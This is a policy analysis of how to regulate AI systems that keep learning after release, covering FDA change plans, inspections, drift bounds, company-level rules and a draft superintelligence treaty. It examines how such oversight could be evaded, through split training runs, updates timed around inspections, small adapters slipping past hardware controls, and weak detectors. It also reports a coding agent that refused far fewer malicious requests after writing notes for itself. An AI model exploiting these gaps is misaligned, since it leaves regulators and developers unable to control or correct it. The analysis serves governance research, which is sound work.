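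Evaluators could test a random sample. If they tested 300 copies and found none above the limit, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all copies were above it. That would be good evidence against a general drift. But with three billion copies, almost 30 million could still be above the limit, and a hostile user's copy is unlikely to be in the sample. Forecasting monitors could help by directing the tests to the copies most likely to have changed, if the monitors work on kinds of experience the sandbox did not include.

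The keynote also describes checks that run during use and take less compute. For example, probes that read a model's internal activity detect harmful content about as well as a separate language model would, with a fraction of the compute. Researchers had not yet applied these checks to continual learning, and according to the keynote they are unlikely to be enough by themselves. For now, testing is most practical when a developer pools what it learns into one model, as Cursor does, because a single series of tests then covers every user.

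## What rules would fit a system with no final version?

Lawmakers have four main ways to regulate a system that keeps changing. They could require a regulator to approve a plan for future changes before release, require inspections on fixed dates, limit how far the system moves from the version that evaluators tested, or place the duties on the company instead of the product. US regulators already approve such plans for medical software. The other three approaches exist mostly as proposals, though some current laws contain parts of them.

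### Change plans approved in advance

In the United States, the manufacturer of AI software that helps diagnose or treat patients often needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The manufacturer generally needs a new authorization before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2019 the FDA proposed a way to avoid repeated reviews, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

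The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and explains the reason for it.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, the effect of one change on another, and the cumulative effect of them all.

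The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), has the same three parts. National Law Review dates it to 18 August 2025. The guidance is nonbinding but is based on a binding law.

A hypothetical program flags possible cancers in photographs of skin. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it whenever clinics have supplied 5,000 new photographs, and to extend it to pictures from two more types of camera. The manufacturer would keep its test photographs separate from its training photographs. If a new version missed a pass mark and the manufacturer couldn't fix the problem, it would record the failure and keep the old version in use.

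The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the last modified version. The comparison with the original guards against bio-creep, the build-up of losses that are each small enough to pass.

Even together, the two comparisons can miss a gradual decline. Suppose the plan allows a loss of one percentage point in the share of cancers that the program finds. If the program first gained five points, it could then lose 0.8 points in each of the next seven updates, and only the eighth would take it more than a point below the original. Feng and colleagues' simulations suggest that it helps to also compare each update with the best earlier version, and a manufacturer could write that into its plan.

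The law also limits drift from one product to the next. Many manufacturers reach the market by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they have to compare the new device with the version the FDA authorized, as it was before any changes under the plan. The modified version becomes a valid comparison only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

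The FDA places software on a range from "locked" to adaptive. A device that changes once a year or less is mostly locked, while one at the other end adapts continuously to new data as doctors use it. A plan has to specify how often changes will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every hospital will receive the same ones. For automatic changes, the FDA suggests that manufacturers limit what the software can alter. The 2024 guidance describes this as an "evolving area" and says only that the FDA "will consider" such plans, so continuous learning was probably still unusual.

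Updating in batches suits this kind of rule better, because the manufacturer can test the software between training and release. Software could run the same tests automatically, but it would need a steady supply of new cases with known answers. For a skin cancer program, the answer may depend on a biopsy result that comes back weeks later.

A manufacturer needs a new authorization for a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, or for a planned change made without following the protocol. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the current version also explains when a change requires a new submission. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. But the FDA doesn't intend to review changes again if they were made under the plan. It relies on the manufacturer to run the tests honestly and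 keep records. For the highest-risk devices, it must refuse approval if the manufacturer's quality controls don't meet its rules.

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. If a system keeps learning after release, changes don't count as substantial modifications when the provider defined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 43(4) applies only to high-risk systems, so it doesn't settle when a provider must reassess a general-purpose model.

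### Why a general-purpose model is harder to plan for

An FDA plan should contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and those changes have to stay within the device's intended use. The FDA believes it would have difficulty judging in advance whether a device would stay safe if the manufacturer changed which conditions or patients it was for. The skin program fits these limits because it does one job and doctors can check its answers against biopsies.

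A general-purpose model has no comparable boundary. Suppose a company plans to train its model every week on customers' programming sessions. The company can name the improvement it wants, such as fixing more bugs, and choose a test for it. But the same sessions might also teach the model to find security flaws, and the company can't list everything the model will learn from them. OpenAI could not tell users exactly how one update had changed GPT-4o's answers even after making it, and describing a change reliably in advance would be harder.

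The company could write a plan that mainly lists what must not change. The plan might allow weekly training as long as the model scores below 45 on a hacking test, refuses at least 98% of a set of harmful requests and gets no new tools. This would give a regulator definite limits to enforce. But it would cover only the dangers that someone had thought to test, while the FDA can also rely on the product being narrow.

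Change plans therefore suit specialized products better, even those built on a general-purpose model. Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, has a narrow purpose and frequent updates, much like the devices the FDA has in mind. A company could describe its weekly changes without predicting how people would use the underlying model elsewhere.

### Inspections on fixed dates

Patel suggests that if a government wants to evaluate AI providers for safety, it should carry out "monthly or quarterly risk inspections", which don't require an inspector to know in advance what a model will learn. He expects companies to update a model every day from millions of work sessions, so the moment between training and deployment will no longer be special. Under his proposal, inspections would follow a schedule, and no one would have to decide whether the latest update was large enough to require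 one. They would examine the risks directly, unlike the audits that Illinois will require, which check a company's compliance.

The right interval depends on how fast a system could improve. Suppose a regulator wants to keep a model's score on a hacking test below a limit C. Inspections take place every T weeks, results take another L weeks, and the score can rise by at most g points a week. The regulator has to act as soon as an inspection finds a score above

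C − g × (T + L)

because a model just above that level could pass C before the next set of results. Take a limit of 50, inspections every 13 weeks and a four-week wait for results. If the score can rise by a quarter of a point a week, the regulator has to act at 45.75. If it can rise by a full point a week, the regulator has to act at 33, which would restrict many models that are nowhere near the limit. Monthly inspections would raise that figure to about 42.

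Nobody knows g in advance, and it may grow. Patel predicts that once deployment becomes part of training, a lead will become more valuable, because the best model will attract more users with harder work and learn more from them. An interval that is short enough in a system's first year may therefore be too long in its second.

A company that knows the date of an inspection could hold back a doubtful update until the day after. To catch this, the regulator could require the company to keep its old checkpoints, then test a random selection from the past month. That would work for a single shared model, but if each customer has a private copy, an inspector would see only a small sample. Inspections also find problems only after they appear, sometimes weeks later, so they protect better against slow growth than against sudden changes.

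Patel proposes inspections as better than pre-deployment checks, but he thinks it would be a mistake to lock in a safety regime now. He argues that nobody knows what AI will look like in a year, let alone in five or ten, so a law written today could entrench an outdated way of dealing with the threats and might even do harm. His example of a model that changes every day supports this, because a law requiring one thorough test before release would give little protection against such a model.

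Others think delay is more dangerous. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that some of the alternatives to testing models may be premature or unworkable, but argue that waiting until current methods have clearly failed could leave governments unprepared. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the US advocacy group ARI, calls for binding federal rules because, it says, all three leading developers have abandoned or sidestepped some of their own safety commitments in the past two years. If that is right, going without a law means relying on promises that companies can change when they become inconvenient.

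The FDA's experience supports both sides. The agency took more than six years to get from its first proposal to its current guidance, so a government that waits for continual learning to arrive may then go a long time without rules. But the FDA was able to revise its guidance only eight months after issuing it, because Congress had put the basic permission into law and left most of the technical detail to documents the agency can change. A law could likewise require regular inspections of leading AI systems and let a regulator decide which tests to run. Patel's argument is strong against fixing the tests in law but weaker against giving someone the power to inspect.

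### Limits on how far a system can change

Dates take no account of how much a system has changed. A model that learned nothing in a quarter would get the same inspection as one that had learned a great deal. Barez's post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of its evaluated state. If it drifted too far, the company would automatically have to evaluate it again. This can be written as

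D(M_t, M_0) ≤ d

where M_0 is the reference version, M_t is the version in use at time t, D is the distance between them and d is the limit. The size of the accumulated change starts the duty, so a company can't avoid it by dividing a large change into small ones.

The rule's effect depends on how it defines distance. The difference between the two sets of weights can understate a change in behaviour, though it is the most obvious measure and the company can calculate it exactly. A small change in weights can have a large effect on behaviour, and a system that writes notes for itself can change its behaviour without changing its weights. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer malicious requests after it had written such notes.

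Measuring distance by behaviour avoids that problem, but if D counts only how many answers have changed, it treats good and bad changes alike. A coding assistant that learned a popular new programming library might exceed the limit, while one that became slightly better at something dangerous might not. A more useful rule would set separate limits for the changes that matter, such as a maximum gain on a hacking test and a maximum fall in refusals.

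The rule also has to specify whether the model can keep learning during the new evaluation. If it does, it may have changed again by the time the results arrive. Pausing learning takes away some of the product's value, but the company then knows which version it is testing. Once the model passes, the tested version becomes the new reference, and the model can drift by another d from there. After ten such evaluations, it could be ten times d from where it started. That is acceptable if each evaluation is thorough, but a regulator who wants to rule out an ability entirely also needs a fixed ceiling.

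Barez's post also proposes detailed logs of what a model learned after release. These could help investigators find the cause of a harmful change, though they would not prevent it. When a model does harm, the fault may lie in its original training, in what it learned from users, or in both.

Logs are more useful if the company also keeps its old checkpoints. Suppose a company saves 1,700 checkpoints in a year and then discovers that its model has stopped refusing a certain kind of request. An investigator can test the middle checkpoint to see whether the fault is already there, then repeat the test on the half of the year that contains the change. Each test halves the possibilities, so 11 tests are enough to find the checkpoint where the fault began (2^11 = 2,048). The log would then show what the model learned just before that. This works if the behaviour changed at one point and stayed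 changed. With a slow decline there may be no single update to find, and a list of the training examples wouldn't by itself show which ones caused the problem.

Another of the post's proposals is for developers to separate the parts of a system that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn. In current models, the same weights hold both. A LoRA adapter leaves the original weights frozen, but it still affects every answer that passes through it. Frozen weights did not protect Shao and colleagues' note-writing agent either. Storing new learning separately makes it easy to remove, because the operator can detach an adapter or delete a file, but it doesn't guarantee that the system behaves safely while the new learning is in use.

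The last proposal is continuous certification, in which regulators would replace a single approval with real-time monitoring of the model's behavior. Instead of visiting once before launch, auditors would need lasting access to the weights, the training data and the way the system updates itself, and the regulator would need a large technical staff. A less demanding step in the same direction is to give each evaluation an expiry date, which the post calls a validity horizon. Evaluators might report that their results hold for three months or until the next drift alarm, whichever comes first.

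According to the post, none of these measures is fully developed. Researchers don't yet have a mature theory of what it means to call a changing system safe, or of which properties survive learning. A regulator could require logs and saved checkpoints now, because they depend mostly on record-keeping. Drift bounds would need agreed tests first, and reliably separating safety behaviour from learning would need a technical advance.

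### Regulating the company

Plans, inspections and drift bounds all apply to a particular system, so a regulator has to identify and track that system. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose instead regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration and suggest other options, such as counting only spending on computing power.

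One reason they prefer this approach is that continual learning makes training compute hard to define. If a model learns while it works, a law could count all the computing power used to run it, but then the total would depend mainly on how popular the model was. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters produces a trillion tokens a day. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the daily total is

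2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23

and the model would use 10^26 operations, the amount in California's definition of a frontier model, in 250 days. A better model with fewer users could take years. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider counting deployment differently, according to how densely the weights are updated, but the law would then have to define a boundary that may be blurred in practice.

Under their proposal, no one would have to decide when a changed model becomes a new one, either. A covered company might regularly report whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any system it was training, storing or deploying, and describe the tests it had used to look for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to increase capability substantially, whether it called that decision a release, an update or a new form of training. The same duty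 would cover weight updates, stored notes and better scaffolds.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with how the United States regulates banks and medicines. What a manufacturer does after making a drug doesn't usually make that drug riskier, so it makes sense to approve each drug. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators watch the bank. A model that learns after release is more like the financial product, because its safety continues to depend on what the company does.

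Regulating the company also covers risks that no test of a single model would reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with two models, a powerful agent without secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but together they could be. A duty on the company can also extend to its security, its staff checks and the systems it uses only internally.

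A company could avoid the proposed rules by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such tricks would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. Continual learning may also make spending harder to measure, as it does with total compute. When the same chips serve customers and train the model, the company has to decide how much of the bill counts as research. This matters less for the largest developers, which would be far above the threshold under any reasonable method.

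A more serious problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below the threshold. A firm that spent $50 million a year updating an open model would not be covered, however capable the model became. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems that are behind the leading ones. They think rules for the largest developers would still be necessary, along with heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) also predicts that regulators will oversee a more diffuse field as progress depends less on giant training runs.

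Lawmakers could also combine the two approaches. As a sensible intermediate step, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a law that would cover any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, and would regulate that developer's risky activities as a whole. California's SB 53 is already close to this in some respects, since it uses a compute threshold to identify developers and requires the larger ones to publish a company-wide safety framework.

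### When users do the teaching

Rules for developers work best when developers control how their models behave. Today, the people who know most about a leading model usually also decide what it can do and which safeguards it has. Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning could separate that knowledge from control. If customers can permanently change a model by using it, much of the control passes to people who don't know how to test the model. Rules about how a company develops its models would then not cover changes after release.

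The strength of this objection depends on the product. Cursor pools what Composer learns from users, chooses the rewards and tests each checkpoint, so it keeps most of the control. A company that hosts a private copy for each customer can still limit what the copy learns and switch learning off. The objection is strongest when customers run the model on their own computers, where the developer may not even know that it has changed. Ball and Ramakrishnan's regular reports would cover products like Composer well and could cover privately hosted copies, but would be of little use for models that customers run themselves.

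Liability raises the same problem after harm has occurred. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective steps to prevent its model from discriminating by race. A software company then retrains the model and sells it as a tool for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the tool for some time and teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients. All three contributed to the result, but none intended it.

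There is a case for holding the insurance agent, the developer or the software company responsible. The agent's use caused the change, but an insurance agent is unlikely to know how to detect it. The developer has the most technical knowledge, but its own model worked properly and it may never have seen the agent's copy. The software company chose to adapt the model for a field with known legal risks, and it could test customers' copies by submitting pairs of invented applications that were identical except for details suggesting the applicant's race. A rule that put the first responsibility on the software company would encourage this testing, provided the company could access the copies. The argument would be weaker if the company had sold the tool to run on the agent's own computer.

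Deliberate misuse is easier in principle. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding a user responsible in some way for intentionally teaching a model to break the law. But investigators may not find that user, and the threat of a lawsuit may not deter a user with little money. The law might then also have to consider whether the developer made such changes too easy. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators may want to control how developers let their models change. A developer could, for example, let customers teach a model new vocabulary but not let their corrections affect how it handles protected characteristics, if it found a technical way to separate the two.

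Regulators might also want to monitor each copy, but this could seriously invade people's privacy. The insurance agent's copy would have learned from clients' medical histories and finances, and an update log detailed enough to explain its behaviour might contain them too. Testing the copy with invented applications would expose much less, but it would not explain why the copy had begun to discriminate, so a court deciding who was at fault might still need the log. A rule could require the company to keep the logs and allow them to be opened only after a copy failed a test or someone reported harm.

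### Adding layers to model assessment

Goemans and colleagues propose several layers of governance in a paper on all gains that do not come from a better underlying model. The table shows how the layers beyond the model itself would apply to systems that keep learning.

| Layer | Who would act | Possible use for a system that keeps learning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Companies whose products add substantially to a model's abilities | Testing the whole product after it has learned, not only the model inside | Finding the few important products among a very large number |
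| Entity | Companies that develop or deploy leading models | Internal review when a system gains an unexpected ability | Can become box-ticking, and has little effect on open models |
| Agent | Developers and operators of AI agents | Limits on access, and identity codes that link an action to a particular copy | Groups of agents can fail in ways that tests of one agent miss |
| Cloud | Companies that rent out computing power | Automated checks for suspicious content or unusual computation | Privacy, cost, and misuse that looks like normal activity |
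| Societal resilience | Governments and the institutions that might suffer harm | Defences that work whichever version caused the problem, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA | Reduces the damage but does not stop a system from becoming dangerous |

Cloud companies could combine these measures in a way that protects privacy. An automated filter might look for signs that a customer was designing a pathogen, and another check might look for a sudden increase in computation. Either signal alone could be innocent, but if both appeared and the customer had no known legitimate reason, the company could inspect a limited set of records. Goemans and colleagues doubt whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially possible, and note that nobody has studied its feasibility in depth.

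They also think developers can improve how they assess models. A developer could ask what someone with a given budget could get a model to do within a given time, instead of trying to find everything it could ever do. After release, the developer could watch public leaderboards and forums for new techniques, and retest its model when one appeared. For continual learning, they suggest that monitoring after deployment could reduce the risk of a safe model drifting into unsafe behaviour, though much depends on how the learning works in practice.

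Critics could object that adding layers spreads scarce expertise too thinly and creates a patchwork of overlapping rules, and that strict entry requirements may protect large companies from smaller competitors. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They respond that governments should prepare a wider range of measures because gains outside the underlying model are becoming more important, though they don't claim that every measure is ready to use.

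In their view, the other layers should complement model assessment, not replace it. Many of the best-known gains from scaffolds and tools came from systems built on leading models, so the model still limits much of what a system can achieve. The newer rules also depend on model tests. A drift bound has to be measured from a thoroughly assessed reference version, and an inspector who finds a score of 46 needs to know whether the model scored 30 or 45 at release.

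## Would a ban on superintelligence catch growth during deployment?

Inspections and drift bounds would let a system keep improving under supervision. Some people instead want governments to stop AI development before it produces superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Their proposals are mostly aimed at companies that set out to build such a system, and are harder to apply to a lawful product that slowly grows into one.

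### Acts, results and methods

A ban can prohibit an act, such as starting a training run above a set size. It can prohibit a result, meaning a system above a stated level of ability. Or it can prohibit a method, such as letting AI systems improve themselves.

Suppose a company lawfully releases a general-purpose assistant in January. The assistant learns from its users through a small weight update every night. In October it passes the level that the law defines as superintelligence, but nobody discovers this until a test in December.

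| What the law prohibits | When the company breaks it |
|---|---|
| Starting a training run above a compute limit | Never, if each night's update counts as a separate run below the limit |
| Developing or operating a system above a stated ability | In October, two months before anyone knows |
| Letting a system improve itself through use | In January, on the first night of learning |

A ban on an act is the easiest to obey, because engineers can estimate the size of a run before they start it. A ban on a result fits the danger best, but the company would break it without changing anything it does. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the company is at fault from October or only from when it knew, or should have known, that it had broken the ban. If customers had private copies, one customer's use might push a single copy past the threshold, which would raise the same problem of divided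 responsibility as Wilf-Townsend's insurance agent. A ban on a method applies long before a system is dangerous, but it would also prohibit harmless products such as Cursor Tab.

### A result described in one sentence

The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its release on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

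The statement bans a result, but its scope depends on how "development" is read. On a broad reading, nightly updates are development because they make the assistant more capable, so the company breaks the ban in October whatever it intended. On a narrow reading, only a project aimed at superintelligence counts. The statement's introduction gives this reading some support by referring to companies with the stated goal of building superintelligence. But the broad reading is better, because the prohibition doesn't mention intent, and the dangers in the introduction, such as loss of control and human extinction, don't depend on what a company meant to build.

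The conditions for lifting the ban depend on scientists being able to judge a project before it starts. If a system improves gradually during deployment, there may be no point at which to do this unless the law requires the company to stop well short of superintelligence.

The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that improves gradually would overtake people at one task after another. It could become better than any human hacker and still not meet this description because it remained mediocre at planning a construction project. The statement is a public appeal, not a draft law, so its signatories could reasonably leave such details to legislators.

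### Small updates under a draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the full text of a treaty that a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce. MIRI expects that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction.

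Under Article I, each member state "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence "by any means". The word "deploy" helps cover the October case, because the company was operating the assistant even if it had not meant to develop it further. The obligation falls on states, which must also prevent such development within their borders. The company would therefore be bound by the law of its own country, which would be accountable to the coalition.

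The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could test that directly, so the treaty relies on compute limits and presumes that anyone who breaks them is trying to create superintelligence.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
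| Above 10^22 FLOP, but within those limits | Needs advance approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without oversight |

Post-training here means any training after pre-training, as well as all further training of models that existed before the treaty. The treaty's technical body could authorize exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles.

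A training run is "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", including fine-tuning and self-play. A nightly update clearly qualifies, but it may be too small to matter. For a model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 5 billion tokens, one update takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level that needs approval. Five such updates a day for a year would use

365 × 5 × (6 × 10^21) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

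or about 110 times the post-training limit. The draft's limits apply to a run, and its article on training contains no rule for adding runs together. If inspectors did add them, the company would exceed the limit with its 17th update, on the fourth day.

The treaty can also be read more strictly. A learning loop that never stops could be a single "computational process", with each update a step within it. Scher and colleagues' own summary supports this reading by describing the limits in terms of "total training FLOP". The company would then need approval before switching the loop on, and its application would have to include all the training data. It couldn't supply data its users had not yet produced, so large-scale live learning would in effect be illegal. This reading fits the treaty's purpose, but a company could get around it by having staff start each update separately. Negotiators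 could close the gap by adding a sentence that requires all training of the same model to be counted together.

Without that sentence, two articles are in tension. Article I prohibits superintelligence by any means, while Article IV expressly allows runs below 10^22 FLOP without oversight. A state whose company reached superintelligence through small runs could argue that the treaty permitted everything the state had allowed. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the limits at once, for up to 30 days without further approval, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

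Stored notes and better scaffolds add nothing to the compute total. The draft treaty allows people to keep running existing models, and its definition of the methods used to create frontier models leaves out prompting. A system that reached superintelligence through its notes would still violate Article I, but the compute limits would give no warning. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model much more capable. But the body's power to require tests covers models produced or retrained under the treaty, and doesn't clearly extend to an older model that has only acquired better notes.

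### Prohibiting self-improvement

The MIRI draft would also require states to prohibit or monitor research on training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs. The same rule covers methods designed to evade the compute limits. A breakthrough in continual learning would probably fall under these rules, so a researcher could break the law before any product used the method. A company could keep using methods that were already in its products when the treaty began.

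It is less clear what happens when a deployed system makes the discovery. The Darwin Gödel Machine found better tools for itself by editing its own code and testing the results. The draft's checks on research include interviews with scientists and monitoring of where they work, but these would not detect a discovery made by software. Barnett (2026), a co-author of the draft, acknowledges this problem in *The Closing Window*. He expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI systems can automate AI research.

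*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for immediate national laws and institutions that would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Two of its four safety conditions bear on growth during deployment. One bans a method of growth, AIs improving other AIs. The other is a limit on general intelligence, which bans a result whatever the method, by keeping systems below superhuman level at general tasks.

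The first condition would apply to a model that trained its successor. Composer is a harder case, because its users' responses supply much of the reward and ordinary software calculates the change to the weights. A critic in the online discussion of *A Narrow Path* objected that the condition would be too unpopular to implement, or too weak to be useful if softened. Learning from use illustrates the difficulty. A strict version could prohibit the existing practice of training on model-generated data. A version limited to AI systems that design new ones on their own would let a pooled assistant keep growing for years. The limit on general intelligence would then have to catch that growth, which someone would have to measure.

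### Can an inspector see a small update?

Under the MIRI draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s has to be in a declared facility. Inspectors could work on site, install cameras and measure power and network use. They would know where the company's assistant was running, but they would have difficulty telling whether the chips were only running it for customers or also changing its weights.

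Power use is unlikely to show the difference. If the model with 200 billion parameters produces a trillion tokens a day, serving customers takes about 4 × 10^23 operations. Five daily updates take 3 × 10^22, or 7.5% as much, and normal changes in customer traffic could hide an increase of that size. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 ways to monitor or control chips, Ansari (2026) reports that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

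Software that combines several signals, such as power, network traffic and memory use, does better. Ansari describes classifiers of this kind that identified AI training with 95% accuracy. The results come from cloud services that cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises the work. The classifiers also only had to distinguish training from other computing jobs in general, and a small update that runs alongside customer traffic on the same model is probably harder to spot.

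Even a classifier with 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms if updates were rare. Suppose an inspector uses one to check 1,000 hours of activity, 20 of which include an update, and it mislabels 5% of the hours with an update and 5% of those without. It would catch 19 of the 20 but also raise 49 false alarms, so only 28% of its alarms would be correct.

Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than serving does. Scher and colleagues suggest using slow cables, so that a facility can run models but not train them. Slow cables would hinder training a large model across many chips. They might not stop someone from training a small LoRA adapter, which requires the chips to exchange far fewer numbers, and they would not stop a system from improving through notes.

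Meters built into the chips could count operations directly. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Even then, a simple count would not distinguish operations used for learning from those used to serve users.

Inspectors would learn more from the weights themselves. If a company declares that its model is frozen, inspectors can compute a short fingerprint from all the weights and compare it with a later one, which would differ if any weight had changed. The MIRI draft also lets inspectors rerun work that the operator has declared. If the recorded weights give a clearly different answer to the same input, something has changed.

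These checks require secure access to the chips, since an operator could show inspectors the approved weights but serve customers with different ones. They also work best when the law requires a frozen model. If the law lets the model keep learning, the fingerprint changes with every update, and inspectors have to test what the system can do.

Smaller clusters would remain outside the system. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. The same cluster would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. A group with a powerful open model could therefore train it in small steps without inspectors on site. States would have to rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect violations.

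### Compute limits that weaken over time

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would after two years allow a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. To keep the same ceiling on ability, the coalition would have to lower the limit to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. At the high end, the limit would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could reach within a week. The range is too wide for a treaty to schedule the reductions in advance.

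The same trend could make small updates more powerful. If it applied to them equally, an update of 6 × 10^21 FLOP two years from now would achieve as much as one nine times as large does today, even at the low end of the estimates. Nobody has measured whether the trend applies to small updates, because the estimates come from whole training runs.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. This would tie the limit to measured ability, though they think it would need "a substantial safety margin" because tests are imprecise.

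Mistakes would also be hard to reverse. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, its developer may be unable to prove that every copy is gone. Training leaves copies on many chips, and files are easy to duplicate. In the example, the company could switch its customers back to September's version in December, but the later checkpoints might survive. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. To be useful, a ban on a result therefore has to stop growth before the system reaches that result.

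### How far below the line a system must stop

A system keeps improving between checks and while officials decide what to do, so the regulator needs a margin, much as a driver needs stopping distance. The margin is

m = g × (T + R) + e

and the regulator has to stop any system that scores above C − m.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, offers a rough illustration. The highest score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. With checks every three months and one month to respond, the margin is

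15 × (3 + 1) / 12 = 5 points

before measurement error. If a test could understate the true score by 3 points, the regulator would have to stop growth 8 points below the line. Monthly checks would reduce the total to 5.5.

The MIRI draft would require states to update their lists of chips every 90 days, clarify another state's concern within five days, and open a suspected site within 24 hours of an inspection order. If tests of ability followed the same timetable, these periods would total 96 days and require a margin of about 4 points, before allowing for error. But an inspection needs the agreement of both the United States and China, and the draft sets no deadline for reaching it. Each month of disagreement would add 1.25 points to the margin.

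The 15-point rate comes from comparing successive new models, most of which came from large training efforts. Nobody has established a comparable rate for a single system that improves in deployment. Cursor's published gains for Composer can't be converted into points on this index. Growth in deployment may be much slower than 15 points a year, or faster if a future system learned well from millions of users at once. The formula also assumes that g doesn't rise between checks. If a system might become better at improving itself, the regulator has to use the highest rate the system could reach before the next response.

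Nobody knows the value of C. Barnett writes that there are no clear points of no return, and that people may recognize a dangerous threshold only after passing it. If experts placed superintelligence anywhere between 200 and 240 on the index, a cautious regulator would have to measure its margin from 200, and that 40-point uncertainty would matter far more than the few points of stopping distance.

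Scher and colleagues deal with this by setting their compute limit very low. They chose 10^24 FLOP partly because it is below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model already in wide use, and leaves a margin for unexpected progress. The limit would also prevent developers from training many new models that are probably safe.

### Does superintelligence need a large training run?

If superintelligence could come only from a large training run, a ban on such runs would be enough, and growth during deployment would hardly matter. Scher and colleagues attribute recent progress mainly to more computing power. They also note that frontier development needs thousands of specialized chips and that data centres with more than 100,000 of them are hard to hide. Composer's small gains from live updates support the view that large runs are necessary, as do the many self-training experiments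 that levelled off.

The opposing view is that these results reflect today's methods. People learn from far less data than current models do, which Scher and colleagues take as a sign that much more efficient methods are possible. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They think another invention that made much better use of fine-tuning or of computation during use would pose a major risk to the treaty and might come with little warning. A solution to continual learning could be such an invention.

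A deployed system could defeat a ban on large training runs without becoming superintelligent, if it became good enough at AI research to find a way of training a dangerous model below the compute limit. Barnett counts such systems as catastrophically dangerous for this reason, and points out that they could speed up research just by running, with no further training. Gradual improvement during deployment might then make a large, visible training run unnecessary.

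The first view is better supported for today's methods, because no published system has come close to superintelligence by learning in deployment. But *A Narrow Path* is a 20-year plan, and Scher and colleagues think their halt might have to last for decades. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold every year for 20 years, it would fall by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The trend may not last that long, and the restrictions on research are meant to stop it. If a treaty's members monitored only large training runs, they would depend on those restrictions working for the whole period. Regular tests of deployed systems would give them another chance to notice if the restrictions had failed.
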